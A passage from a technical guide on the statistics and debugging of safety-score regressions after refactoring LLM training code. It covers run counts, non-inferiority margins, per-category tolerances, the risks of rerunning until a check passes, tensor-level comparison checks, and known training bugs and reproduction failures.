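The plan also depends on how accurately σ is estimated. The checkpoint component of 4 came from only five runs, and its interval ran from 1.3 to 44. The team would need 7 runs per arm to detect a three-point drop at the low end of that interval, and more than 100 at the high end. It makes sense to treat the initial estimate as provisional and recalculate it as old-code runs accumulate.

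### Where extra effort helps

Training runs cost much more than test prompts, so teams are tempted to make up for having few runs by testing on more prompts. A decision study, a method from generalizability theory, can check whether this works. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes it as the second of two steps. The first study estimates the variance components, and the decision study uses them to predict the precision of untried designs.

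For a refactor, the team should calculate the standard error of the difference between the arms, dividing each variance component by the number of independent draws that the design averages over. The textbook goal is instead a high generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that comes from real differences between models. That coefficient has the same fault here as the factory's acceptance ratio, because differences between seeds count as signal.

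To see what more prompts would do, the team first has to split the checkpoint component of 4. Part of it reflects how each checkpoint happens to do on those particular 500 prompts, and the 65 flips show roughly how large that part is. They imply a variance of 2.6 squared points for the difference between two checkpoints, and the two error components explain 2 of those. The remaining 0.6 is 0.3 per checkpoint, which leaves 3.7 that no number of prompts can remove. With r runs per arm, n prompts, q judges and m repeats per judge, the squared standard error is

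(2/r) × [3.7 + 0.3 × (500/n) + 0.5/q + (500/n)/(qm)]

| Runs per arm | Prompts | Judges | Repeats | Graded answers per arm | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 3 | 10 | 150,000 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 2,500 | 1.5 |

A second training run improves precision more than 149,500 extra graded answers do. With one run per arm, the standard error cannot fall below 2.7 points, however many answers are graded.

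Returns diminish quickly even without retraining. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* compares 360 designs using the components from the safety data. Three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. The full experiment, with five wordings and eight repeats, cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the baseline cost.

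A team can't use a decision study to plan for a component that the first study couldn't measure. All five checkpoints in the gauge example came from the old code, so they can't show whether the judges would react differently to the new code's style.

### Choosing a test that can show a drop

For a comparison of two checkpoints, Kübler and colleagues derive the approximate power of the flip test as

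1 − Φ(1.645 − Δ√(N/p))

where N is the number of prompts, p is the share that flip, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a drop of a given size, more flips make detection harder. With 500 prompts and a flip rate of 13%, the test finds a true three-point drop about 58% of the time. With a flip rate of 5%, it finds the same drop 91% of the time, because fewer gains and losses obscure it.

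Prompts on which the two checkpoints always agree add nothing to the test's power, because removing them raises Δ and p by the same factor by which it lowers N. Removing them also saves compute, which is why Kübler and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts most likely to flip.

Keeping only the prompts on which runs differ doesn't reduce the number of training runs needed. Suppose half of the 500 prompts get the same verdict in every run of either version. Dropping them doubles both the regression in points (Δ) and the spread between runs (σ), so σ/Δ and the required number of runs, n, stay the same. The team saves only on inference, which takes less compute than training.

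Choosing among whole benchmarks can help more. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for benchmarks on which small models rank training datasets the same way as large ones. They defined a benchmark's signal as the largest score gap between any two models, and its noise as the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of a training run, both divided by the average score. Neither predicted this agreement well alone, but their ratio explained 63% of the variation in agreement across benchmarks.

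Using more questions didn't always help. A subset of 16 subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the whole exam and ranked datasets correctly 2.6 percentage points more often. Subjects with low ratios often had flawed questions. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

A team can get a rough measure of noise from one training run by checking how much each benchmark score varies between the last checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these models also tended to vary a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run. The measure can help a team identify which metrics are likely to be unstable, but the team still needs repeated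 runs because a single run can miss a collapse that happens only occasionally.

Their measure of signal is less useful for a refactor. A benchmark that separates 25 pretraining datasets may miss a bug that cuts off long conversations. A short list of faults that the new code could plausibly contain is a better guide to which tests to include.

### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

Suppose the team trains three runs per arm, finds no significant difference and merges the refactor. In the gauge example, a two-sided t-test with that many runs misses a true three-point regression more than three times in four. A non-significant result was likely whether or not the code was at fault, so it's very weak evidence that the code is fine.

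If a team blocks a release only when the evidence of excessive harm is significant, a noisier test is also easier to pass, so the team can get almost any refactor approved by training too few runs. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates approval rates for a new model that is 20 points worse, when the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The rule above approves this model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a rule that requires significant evidence of acceptable performance.

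Drug regulators face the same problem when they judge whether a new drug is acceptably close to an existing one. They use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the new drug is unacceptably worse unless the data rule that out. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), researchers fix a margin for the acceptable loss of effectiveness in advance. They then calculate a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the loss and conclude non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies below the margin. A drug that is worse by the full margin then has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing.

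For a refactor, the non-inferiority margin is the largest fall the team will accept as harmless. Suppose it is three points, and the new code's average is 0.5 points below the old code's. With the variance components from the gauge example and five runs per arm, the standard error is 1.48 points. The upper end of the interval for the fall is 0.5 + 2.31 × 1.48 = 3.9 points, which is above the margin, so the refactor fails. With 12 runs per arm and the same observed fall, the standard error is 0.96 points and the upper end is 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.96 = 2.5 points, so it passes. Failing with five runs means that a loss of more than three points is still possible, not that the code is worse.

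A drop can also be real but acceptable. If 40 runs per arm showed an average fall of 1.5 points, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.5. The new code would almost certainly be worse, but it would still pass. The team might look for the cause anyway, since a refactor shouldn't change the score at all.

The run-count formula also works for planning this test if the team replaces Δ with the margin minus the expected true fall. With a three-point margin, the team needs 13 runs per arm for a 90% chance of passing if the new code is exactly as good as the old, and 19 if it is half a point worse. With a one-point margin and no true fall, it needs 116 runs per arm for the same chance.

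An insensitive measurement can make a non-inferiority test pass a model that has got worse, whereas in an ordinary test for a drop it leads to missed findings. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial unable to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. For example, if every checkpoint passes a safety test 99.9% of the time, nearly any refactor would be judged non-inferior on that test.

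In medical trials, the most direct safeguard is a third arm that receives a placebo. If the trial doesn't show a difference between the established drug and the placebo, its finding that the new drug is just as good means little. An alignment team could do the same with a run it has deliberately damaged, for example by leaving out a fifth of the safety examples. If that run's score doesn't fall, the team should fix the test before relying on it.

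### Who should set the margin?

The FDA guidance leaves the margin to clinical judgment about how much of the old drug's benefit the new drug must preserve. An earlier EMA guideline required both clinical and statistical justification and offered no rule that fits every case. For a safety metric, the equivalent judgment should be made by whoever answers for the harm, such as the head of the safety team. The engineers who want to merge the refactor should not choose the margin, because they have an interest in a wide one.

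A margin is easier to judge when it is expressed as a number of failures. In the running case, a three-point margin would allow 170 unsafe answers per thousand test requests instead of 140, or 30,000 more per million real requests if those resembled the test. Whoever sets the margin may decide that this increase is tolerable for rude replies but not for help with weapons. They have to decide before the results arrive, because afterwards it's too easy to choose a margin that the observed interval already meets. If the budget allows only five runs per arm, the team should tell them that the comparison can't support a three-point margin, and let them choose between paying for more runs and accepting more risk.

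Losses that a team accepts add up, just as the ones it misses do. Four refactors that each lower the score by two points could all pass a test that allows a three-point drop, leaving the model eight points worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference, or tracking the total loss against a set limit. With a fixed reference, the fourth refactor would very probably fail.

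An average can hide a severe failure in a small category. Suppose 25 of the 500 prompts ask for help with mass-casualty weapons, and the new code fails five more of them than the old code. The overall pass rate falls by only one point, well inside the margin, but the pass rate in the category that matters most falls by 20 points. If the new code also passes five more prompts in other categories, the overall pass rate doesn't change at all.

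Zhang and colleagues therefore give every category, or slice, its own tolerance, and release a model only if it passes in all of them. This rule doesn't need the usual correction for multiple tests, because a model that is unacceptable in one slice can be released only if it passes in that slice, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are. In their simulation with 32 slices, where the model was slightly beyond the tolerance in one, this rule released the harmful model in 2.6% of trials, while a rule that blocked release only for statistically significant harm released it in 99.7%.

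Testing each slice separately reduces statistical power, because a good model has to pass every test. Zhang and colleagues tried their method on small networks that read handwritten digits, with a three-point tolerance and 35 to 37 test images per digit, which is still more than a slice of 25 prompts. The method rejected every candidate, including updates with better average accuracy.

For failures that should almost never happen, the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the rate could be. If a model passes all of n independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. No failures in 25 prompts is therefore compatible with a rate as high as about 12%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and the claim covers only that checkpoint. The same logic applies to training runs that collapse. Five healthy runs of the new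 code are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 45%. Severe categories therefore need many more prompts than their share of ordinary traffic suggests, and a person should read every failure in them.

### Trying again until it passes

Teams tend to rerun a recipe that scores badly, in case a machine failed or the seed was unlucky, but they rarely rerun one that scores well. This biases the verdict toward passing. If a worse recipe passes the release test 30% of the time, it has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of passing at least once in three tries.

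Reporting the best run has the same effect on the score. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is two points in the gauge example and would hide two thirds of a three-point regression. Messing, citing Singh and colleagues (2025), gives the example of Meta, which tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking where users vote on models, and published only the best score.

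Testing many candidates makes a team more likely to release a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 models that were all slightly beyond the tolerance, tested each at the 5% level and released any that passed. They released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

The simplest protection is to set the number of runs for both arms in advance and count them all. The team can replace a run that died from a hardware fault if it decides without looking at the score and applies the same rule to the old code. It can't discard a run for scoring badly. If somebody fixes a bug, the fixed code is a new candidate and needs new runs.

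Fixing the number of runs in advance can be wasteful when the answer is obvious early, but checking after every run and stopping at the first significant result causes more false alarms. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%. A sequential design allows early stopping by using a stricter significance threshold at each check. For two planned checks, a standard choice is to test at 2.9% each time, which keeps the overall rate at about 5%. The team might train five runs per arm and test, then train five more per arm and test all ten only if the first result was inconclusive.

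Newer methods allow a check after every observation by treating the test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing changed. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it each time, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. In that case the wealth would have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop at that point with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. Suppose the team trains old and new runs in pairs and bets half its wealth each time that the new run will score lower. Each correct bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each wrong one by 0.5, so eight correct bets in a row bring it to 25.6, enough to stop. Staking everything each time would still take five correct bets in a row, and a single wrong one would end the test by reducing the wealth to zero. Being able to stop at any time makes a regression harder to detect,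 especially with so few training runs.

These methods work better on prompts, which are plentiful. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use betting to decide whether an update has improved a model, worsened it or left it within a set tolerance. A judge model predicts the outcome for every prompt, and human reviewers label one prompt at a time until the evidence is conclusive. Their method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives, partly because it doesn't neglect prompts on which the judge is confident, where one mistake can conceal a large loss. A team could use it to limit the human review of two finished checkpoints, but the result would apply only to those checkpoints, not to the code.

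### When retraining is too expensive

Few teams can train 26 models to approve a refactor. The cheaper options all replace some of the evidence with an assumption.

A team can use the checkpoints it has kept from earlier retrainings of an unchanged recipe as a bank of old-code runs. With 20 runs in the bank and five new ones, the standard error in the gauge example is 2.35 × √(1/5 + 1/20), or 1.17 points, compared with 1.48 for five fresh runs in each arm. The minimum detectable drop, with σ known, falls from 4.8 to 3.8 points, and the team trains five models instead of ten. To detect a three-point drop, the team needs 10 new runs with this bank, and at least 7 with a bank of any size, because the new runs are noisy too.

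A team that compares new runs with the bank assumes that the old code would still produce the same scores today. Medical researchers make a similar assumption, which the EMA calls the constancy assumption, about an established drug when they rely on its past trials. The team can remove changes in measurement by generating new answers from the banked checkpoints on the current evaluation stack and grading both arms together. This doesn't remove changes in training, such as a new GPU driver or an edited dataset. Running the old code once more is a partial check, but with 20 runs in the bank, the new score would have to differ from their average by about five points to look suspicious.

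A team can also repeat only the last stage, starting both arms from the same earlier checkpoint. If SFT again contributes 3 of the 4 squared points of checkpoint variance, six runs per arm are enough to find a three-point drop. The result applies only to that starting checkpoint, so using two or three different ones is safer. This approach also requires that the refactor didn't change the earlier stages, which is doubtful if they share a data loader or a chat template with the last one. It may not save much time either, since the final RL run took more than half of Olmo 3's nine days.

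A smaller model trained with the same recipe can take little enough compute to repeat the run 20 times, but the results are useful only if the change affects it as it would the full model. Heineman and colleagues tested something similar by checking how often two pretraining datasets ranked in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with billion-parameter models. The rankings matched for 93% of pairs on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 89% on MMLU. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems that such small models can hardly solve, they matched for 46%, no better than chance. When the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the correct solution instead of whether their answers were right, agreement on GSM8K rose to 77%.

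Those comparisons were between datasets, not versions of the code, but the lesson about scores near the floor should carry over. A proxy that refuses almost nothing, or almost everything, can't show a change in refusals. Some faults also appear only at full scale, such as an error in how the code splits a large model across many GPUs. A clear drop in the small model's score is a good reason to hold back the refactor. An unchanged score is much weaker evidence that the refactor is safe, so the team should still train the full model at least once with the new code to catch a large failure.

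## How can a team find out which change caused the drop?

Comparing finished runs can show that scores fell, but not why. Between the 86% result and the 83% result, the team may have rewritten the data loader, installed a newer inference engine and edited the judge's prompt. To find the cause, the team can repeat parts of the old measurement and the old training, starting with the parts that take the least compute.

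### From regrading to retraining

| Step | If the drop appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grade the old checkpoint's saved answers again with today's judge | The judge, its prompt or the script that reads its replies changed | Grading is not the cause |
| 2. Generate new answers from the old checkpoint on the new evaluation stack | The prompts, chat template, engine, hardware or decoding settings changed | The difference lies in the checkpoints |
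| 3. Repeat the last training stage with old and new code, from the same earlier checkpoint | The fault is in the code for that stage | The cause is an earlier stage or chance |
| 4. Retrain the whole recipe with old and new code | The new code produces weaker checkpoints on average | Any regression is too small for this number of runs to detect |

The first two steps take minutes or hours and involve no training, so a few repeats give a clear answer. The second step alone can explain a large drop, since scores differed so much between engines in the tests by Pape and colleagues. The last two steps produce new checkpoints, so they need several runs per arm.

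A team can take these steps only if it kept the old answers, the old checkpoint and a working copy of the old software. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a failed diagnosis. The setup used a small add-on model to speed up generation by guessing upcoming tokens for the main model to check. The main model accepted 28% of the guesses in an early run, but only 0.05% with the same two models and a later version of the SGLang engine. The software reported no error. Verma could not establish that the new version caused the drop, because nobody had saved the full launch command of the first run.

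### Exchanging checkpoints and evaluation stacks

If the old evaluation stack still runs, the team can score both checkpoints on both stacks. Take another refactor, after which the score falls from 84.0% to 81.0%, with two answers to each of 500 prompts:

| | Old evaluation stack | New evaluation stack |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| New checkpoint | 83.5% | 81.0% |

Moving to the new evaluation stack lowers each checkpoint's score by 2.5 points. Replacing the old checkpoint with the new one lowers the score by 0.5 points on either stack. The evaluation change therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the 3-point drop, and the training change accounts for 0.5.

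The 2.5-point estimate is the more reliable of the two because it compares each checkpoint with itself, so run-to-run variation doesn't affect it. If we take the error component from the gauge example and halve it because each prompt has two answers, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 points and a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.9.

The 0.5-point difference is between one checkpoint from each version of the code. In the gauge example, the checkpoint component alone gives such a difference a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the true effect of the new training code could be anywhere from a 6-point drop to a 5-point gain. The exchange revealed a fault in the evaluation, but it doesn't rule out one in the training code.

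The effects aren't always additive. Suppose the refactor changed the chat template in both the training and the evaluation code, and the scores in the same four cells are 84, 78, 77 and 83. Each checkpoint scores higher with the template it was trained on. The new checkpoint therefore looks seven points worse on the old stack and five points better on the new one. Averaging those two differences would be meaningless. The useful comparison is between the two scores where the checkpoint and template match, 84 and 83.

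### Checks that need no statistics

A refactor should often leave the computation itself unchanged, and a team can test that directly, before it retrains anything.

The team first compares the data that reaches the model. It runs the same few hundred conversations through both versions and checks that the token IDs, the order of the examples and the mask that marks which tokens the model learns from all match. These are whole numbers, so rounding can't cause a difference.

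*Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) gives a good reason to start there. Tran and Dang fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on medical questions with two independently written training programs, and comparing them exposed 17 faults. Two were arithmetic errors of the kind engineers usually look for, and fixing them changed the loss on held-out text by 0.0003. The most damaging fault was that one program formatted the conversations with a generic chat template instead of Qwen's own. Fixing that changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much. Before the fix, every training metric had looked healthy, and both unit tests and a comparison of the untrained model's loss had missed the fault.

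The next check is to give both versions the same weights and the same batch, then compare the loss, the gradients and the weights after a few updates. Comparing all three helps because a program can calculate the right loss but the wrong gradients, or the right gradients but the wrong update. In *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), Tran and Dang ran this check against llm.c, a well-documented program for training GPT-2. Losses differed by 0.000007, gradients by at most 0.00002 across 148 sets, and losses after ten updates by 0.0001. They also checked their benchmark script by scoring OpenAI's released GPT-2, and got 29.55% on 10,042 questions, the same as llm.c's script. A team can test a rewritten evaluation script in the same way.

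How close the results should be depends on what the refactor changed:

| Intended change | What should still match |
|---|---|
| Renamed functions, moved files, new configuration format | Everything, to the last bit, with deterministic settings on the same machine |
| Rewritten data loader | Tokens, masks and order exactly |
| New kernels, more GPUs or a different way of splitting the model | Tokens exactly, and loss and gradients within rounding |
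| Lower numerical precision | Tokens exactly, and loss and gradients within a wider tolerance |
| New order of random draws | Loss and gradients, once both versions get the same batch with dropout switched off |

Deterministic settings have to cover more than the seed. To make two RL runs identical, LMSYS also had to use a fixed method for combining results across GPUs and go back to an older attention kernel.

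### How close is close enough?

Where rounding can differ, the team needs a tolerance. Tran and Dang used llm.c's fixed limit of 0.01. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, argue against fixed limits, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and because parts of a model use different precisions. They measure the tolerance instead:

1. Run the trusted code on one batch and save the intermediate results of every layer.
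2. Run it again with tiny random changes to the input, about as large as a rounding error.
3. Record how far each intermediate result moves.
4. Run the new code on the original batch, and flag any result that differs from the trusted one by much more than that.

They measure the difference between two arrays A and B as

‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In a correct program that split the model across GPUs, the differences were about as large as a single rounding error. In the two buggy programs they plotted, the differences were about 100 times that size, so the exact threshold hardly mattered.

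The method found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training large models. It detected one of the known bugs in 54 seconds. Teams usually watch the loss instead, and in the buggy run that took about 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3% from the correct run. To locate a bug, Jiang and colleagues give each layer the same input in both versions, so that an error in one layer can't spread to the next. Their mathematical argument covers transformer layers with freshly initialised weights, but an alignment team starts from a trained model, so it should measure the tolerance on the checkpoint it will train.

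Matching early loss curves is a weaker check than matching one batch, but it covers errors that build up over many updates. Two short runs of the old code can show how much the curves normally differ. When Tran and Dang repeated their GPT-2 reference run on different hardware, the loss at step 2,000 changed by 0.0035. They then had a monitoring program stop any run whose held-out loss was more than 5% above the reference at three evaluations in a row, because a single evaluation is noisy. A limit that wide catches only serious faults, such as the wrong chat template in their other study, which had raised the loss by 5.8%.

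Loss curves are much less informative without a reference run. *Deep4ge* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise faulty training runs from their recorded measurements. The better classifier scored 0.15 with the final values and 0.23 with the whole history, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The gradient-accumulation fault

In October 2024, many developers learned that their training code had been averaging the loss incorrectly. The original account is Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by Daniel and Michael Han, who make fine-tuning software. They credit one researcher with noticing the problem in 2021 and another, Benjamin Marie, with rediscovering it a week before their post.

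Gradient accumulation splits a batch that is too large for a GPU's memory into small batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. It should give the same result as processing the whole batch together. The correct loss is the total over all tokens divided by the number of tokens. Faulty code in Hugging Face's Transformers library and others instead averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages.

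Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The faulty code calculates (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5. The correct loss is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0)/100 = 1.1. The gradients are wrong in the same way, because each token in the 10-token batch counts nine times as much as a token in the 90-token batch.

To find the cause, the Hans trained with 16 examples per update and split them in different ways, from one at a time to all 16 together. The loss curves should have matched, but the loss was higher the more they split the batch. Many people blamed rounding, but adding up the gradients in 32-bit precision had made no difference. When the Hans removed the division by the number of tokens, all the curves matched, so the division had to be the problem. Their post also offers a proof that the fault always raises the loss, but it assumes every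 example has the same total loss. Without that assumption, the fault can lower the loss. For example, if the 10 tokens above had a mean loss of 0.5, the faulty figure would be 0.75 and the correct one 0.95.

Refusals are often short, so the faulty average may give them extra weight. A library upgrade that corrects the average removes that weight, and the model may then refuse less. The upgrade would have caused a real drop, so a safety team could wrongly conclude that the new code is faulty. The team should adjust its data mix instead of restoring the old average.

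Unsloth and Hugging Face had a fix for Transformers within two days of the post. A 2026 change to the library, *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*, corrected the same denominator again so that it no longer counts tokens the model never has to predict.

### What the fault costs in points

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found the same averaging fault in OpenRLHF, another training framework, together with a worse one. DeepSpeed, a library that OpenRLHF uses to save GPU memory, can keep the optimiser's data in ordinary memory. A change in September 2024 made it copy only the first small batch's gradients there, so the optimiser ignored the rest of each batch. Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults separately and together, and trained a 7B maths model with three seeds each time:

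| SFT code | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Both faults | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Independent framework | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimiser fault lowered scores by about five points, roughly ten times the standard error of the difference. The averaging fault lowered them by 0.8 points in one comparison and 0.6 in the other. Neither of the averaging differences reaches the usual significance threshold in a two-sided Welch's test with three runs per arm. A team looking only at scores could not have shown that the averaging was wrong, although two small batches are enough to make the error plain.

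Both faults left signs in the training logs. The optimiser fault shifted the average loss and made the gradients look much smaller than they should have, while the averaging fault made the loss vary more. But neither fault caused a crash, and several research groups published new training methods that beat an SFT baseline weakened by these faults. With the faults fixed, ordinary SFT followed by RL beat the best of those methods by 3.8 points on maths.

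### When an engine upgrade changes the training

In reinforcement learning, the trainer compares the token probabilities that the inference engine reports with its own. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the mismatch as the ratio

k = p / q

where p is the trainer's probability and q the engine's, both for the same weights. If the two programs agree, k is 1 for every token.

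Hugging Face's *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026), by Pardinas and Kamalloo, describes an upgrade that broke this agreement. They moved an RL system from version 0.8.5 of the vLLM engine to version 0.18.1, which is largely a rewrite. With the same workload, the reward soon drifted away from the old curve. They had to fix four things:

- The new engine reported probabilities from before it applied the temperature and other sampling settings, while the trainer expected them from after.
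- New defaults switched on a cache that could reuse calculations made before the latest weight update.
- The engine handled weight updates in the middle of generation differently, and fell further behind the trainer.
- The trainer calculated the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, and the engine didn't.

The first fault is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.69 and 0.31. If the engine reports 0.6 for the first token and the trainer calculates 0.69, the ratio is 1.15 even though the weights are identical.

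Fixing the first of the four faults brought the average ratio very close to 1, but training still didn't match the old run. Checking only the average would have missed the other three faults. Once all four were fixed, reward and the other training measures closely followed the old run. The post shows only one run per configuration, so we can't tell how much of the small remaining gap is due to chance.

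Pardinas and Kamalloo also report that batch-invariant kernels, which make inference deterministic, did not remove the mismatch. They had at first suspected that the training objective needed a correction for mismatched probabilities, but adding one at that point could have hidden the faults in the engine. Earlier experiments cited by *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) support their caution, because the outcome of each correction depended on where the mismatch came from.

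A team can test an engine upgrade before training by having the old and new engines assign probabilities to the same few hundred answers. Verma compares the full distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical, and rejects any speed-up that produces a divergence above 0.05 per token. Storing the engine's attention cache in 8-bit numbers produced 7.61. Verma also requires a short RL run followed by a test on 500 held-out questions. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how its developers made the engine and trainer agree exactly, with one training library, by checking every kernel call used to calculate the probabilities.

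### Searching the commit history

When the direct checks find nothing, the team can search its commits, the individual changes saved in the code's history. The usual method is to test the middle commit. If it's bad, the fault first appeared in that commit or an earlier one. Otherwise, it appeared later. Each test halves the number of commits that could have caused the fault, so six tests are enough for 64 commits.

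This search works well when every test gives the right answer. Suppose commit 20 introduced the fault, but commit 32 passes by chance. The search moves on to commits 33 to 64, which all contain the fault. Every later test correctly fails, and the search wrongly identifies commit 33 as the cause. The only sign of the error is that all the verdicts after the first are the same.

If each verdict is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time. A team looking for a three-point regression with one model per commit could sensibly call a commit bad if its score is below the midpoint between the old and new averages. With the gauge example's standard deviation of 2.35 points per run, each verdict would be right 74% of the time, and all six would be right only 16% of the time. To find the correct commit with 95% probability, the team would need 14 runs at each step, or 84 in total,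 which is about two years of training at Olmo 3's pace.

Searching for a fault in the evaluation is far more practical, because the team can test one saved checkpoint throughout. For the 2.5-point effect in the exchange, with a standard deviation of 1 point per evaluation, a team that runs four evaluations at each of the six steps will reach the right verdict at every step 96% of the time. That takes 24 evaluations and no training. A test with no noise, such as checking whether the loss on a fixed batch has changed, is best because it needs only one run per commit.

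The team can also track the probability that each commit caused the drop, instead of discarding half of the commits after each test. A test result that is right 74% of the time then makes some commits less likely without ruling them out, so later tests can correct a mistake. Whichever method it uses, the team should finish by reverting the suspected commit in the latest code and testing again with more runs.

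Halving also works only if one commit caused the whole drop. If three changes each lower the score by a point, the scores decline gradually and the midpoint rule fails. The fault may also lie outside the team's own code. The DeepSpeed error would appear in a team's history only as a new version number, and only if the team records its library versions there.

### What each kind of check misses

Direct checks cover only the inputs and steps that the team compares. A loader that cuts off long conversations will pass if the fixed batch contains only short ones, so the batch should include the longest conversations, multi-turn conversations, refusals and anything else the recipe treats specially. A stale cache causes no error until the weights have changed at least once. Tran and Dang had two complete programs to compare, but they don't credit any of their listed checks with exposing seven of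 the 17 faults they recorded, including a precision setting that the program read and then ignored.

*torchtest2* (2026) describes TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules from good training runs and automatically checks new runs for violations. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step.

Comparing scores across repeated runs can reveal any fault that affects them, including faults nobody thought to look for. But with five runs per arm, the smallest drop detectable in the gauge example is about five points. The averaging fault in OpenRLHF had a far smaller effect, and a direct check would find it in seconds.

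A direct check also can't show how much a fault matters. A team under pressure to explain a three-point drop may stop at the first bug it finds. A team using OpenRLHF could have done this after correcting the average, leaving most of the drop unexplained. After each fix, the team should measure again to see how much of the drop remains.

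## What have reproduction reports and incident reviews found?

Published investigations seldom include all of these checks. Most start with one disappointing score and stop when someone finds a plausible cause or gives up.

### Zephyr and settings tuned around a fault

Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, in 2023. Its recipe was SFT on conversations, then DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of answers rated by GPT-4. *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* reports that a bug in the learning-rate scheduler ended SFT early and that a few thousand of the preference labels used for DPO were wrong.

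The best settings changed once the maintainers had accounted for both faults. The original DPO stage made three passes through the data with β at 0.1, where β controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point. After the corrections, one pass with β at 0.01 was enough for comparable performance. The note reports no repeated runs, so "comparable" is a loose standard here. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* points out that many people already regarded the MT-Bench differences between Zephyr's training lengths as noise.

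A team that checks a refactor by keeping every setting fixed can mistake a bug fix for a regression. As with the gradient-accumulation fault, corrected code can score lower if someone tuned the old settings to compensate for the error, and the remedy is to retune them.

Other people's attempts to match Zephyr's scores went less well. *Can't Reproduce MT Bench Results* describes running the benchmark's standard scripts on the published weights of a related model, Zephyr-7B-Gemma, and getting 5.70 out of 10 instead of the published 7.81. Trying another chat template didn't help. Because the user did no training, variation between training runs can't explain the gap, so the cause must lie in generation or grading.

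The user's first-turn average is 5.696203, which is 450/79, but MT-Bench has 80 questions, so the script seems to have lost a grade. One missing grade could change the overall average by only about 0.03, so the two-point gap remains unexplained. Grading the publisher's saved answers would have exposed a changed judge within minutes.

Another user trained the DPO stage with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the frozen weights. To fit the training on a single GPU, the user cut the batch size from 4 to 1. The resulting model scored 1.88 on MT-Bench. The downloaded SFT checkpoint got a normal 6.37 when the same user scored it, so the problem was probably in the DPO stage rather than the evaluation.

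The smaller batch is an obvious possible cause of the collapse. The model card for the official version, *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, lists a batch of 4 and a learning rate of 0.000005. With a quarter of the batch and the same learning rate, the model gets four times as many updates, each noisier. But the user trained only once, so nobody knows whether the batch size or an unlucky seed was responsible. A second run that accumulated four small batches per update would have been a good test.

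### A misprinted batch size

A better-documented case comes from Open Instruct, the training code of the research institute Ai2. In February 2025, the GitHub user tianbuwei retrained the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, one of Ai2's open models, and got very different scores from the published ones. In *On the reproduction of the 8B-DPO model*, tianbuwei (2025) posted the full training command and pointed out that the Tülu 3 paper gave a batch size of 32, which the user had followed, but the settings in Ai2's script multiplied out to 128.

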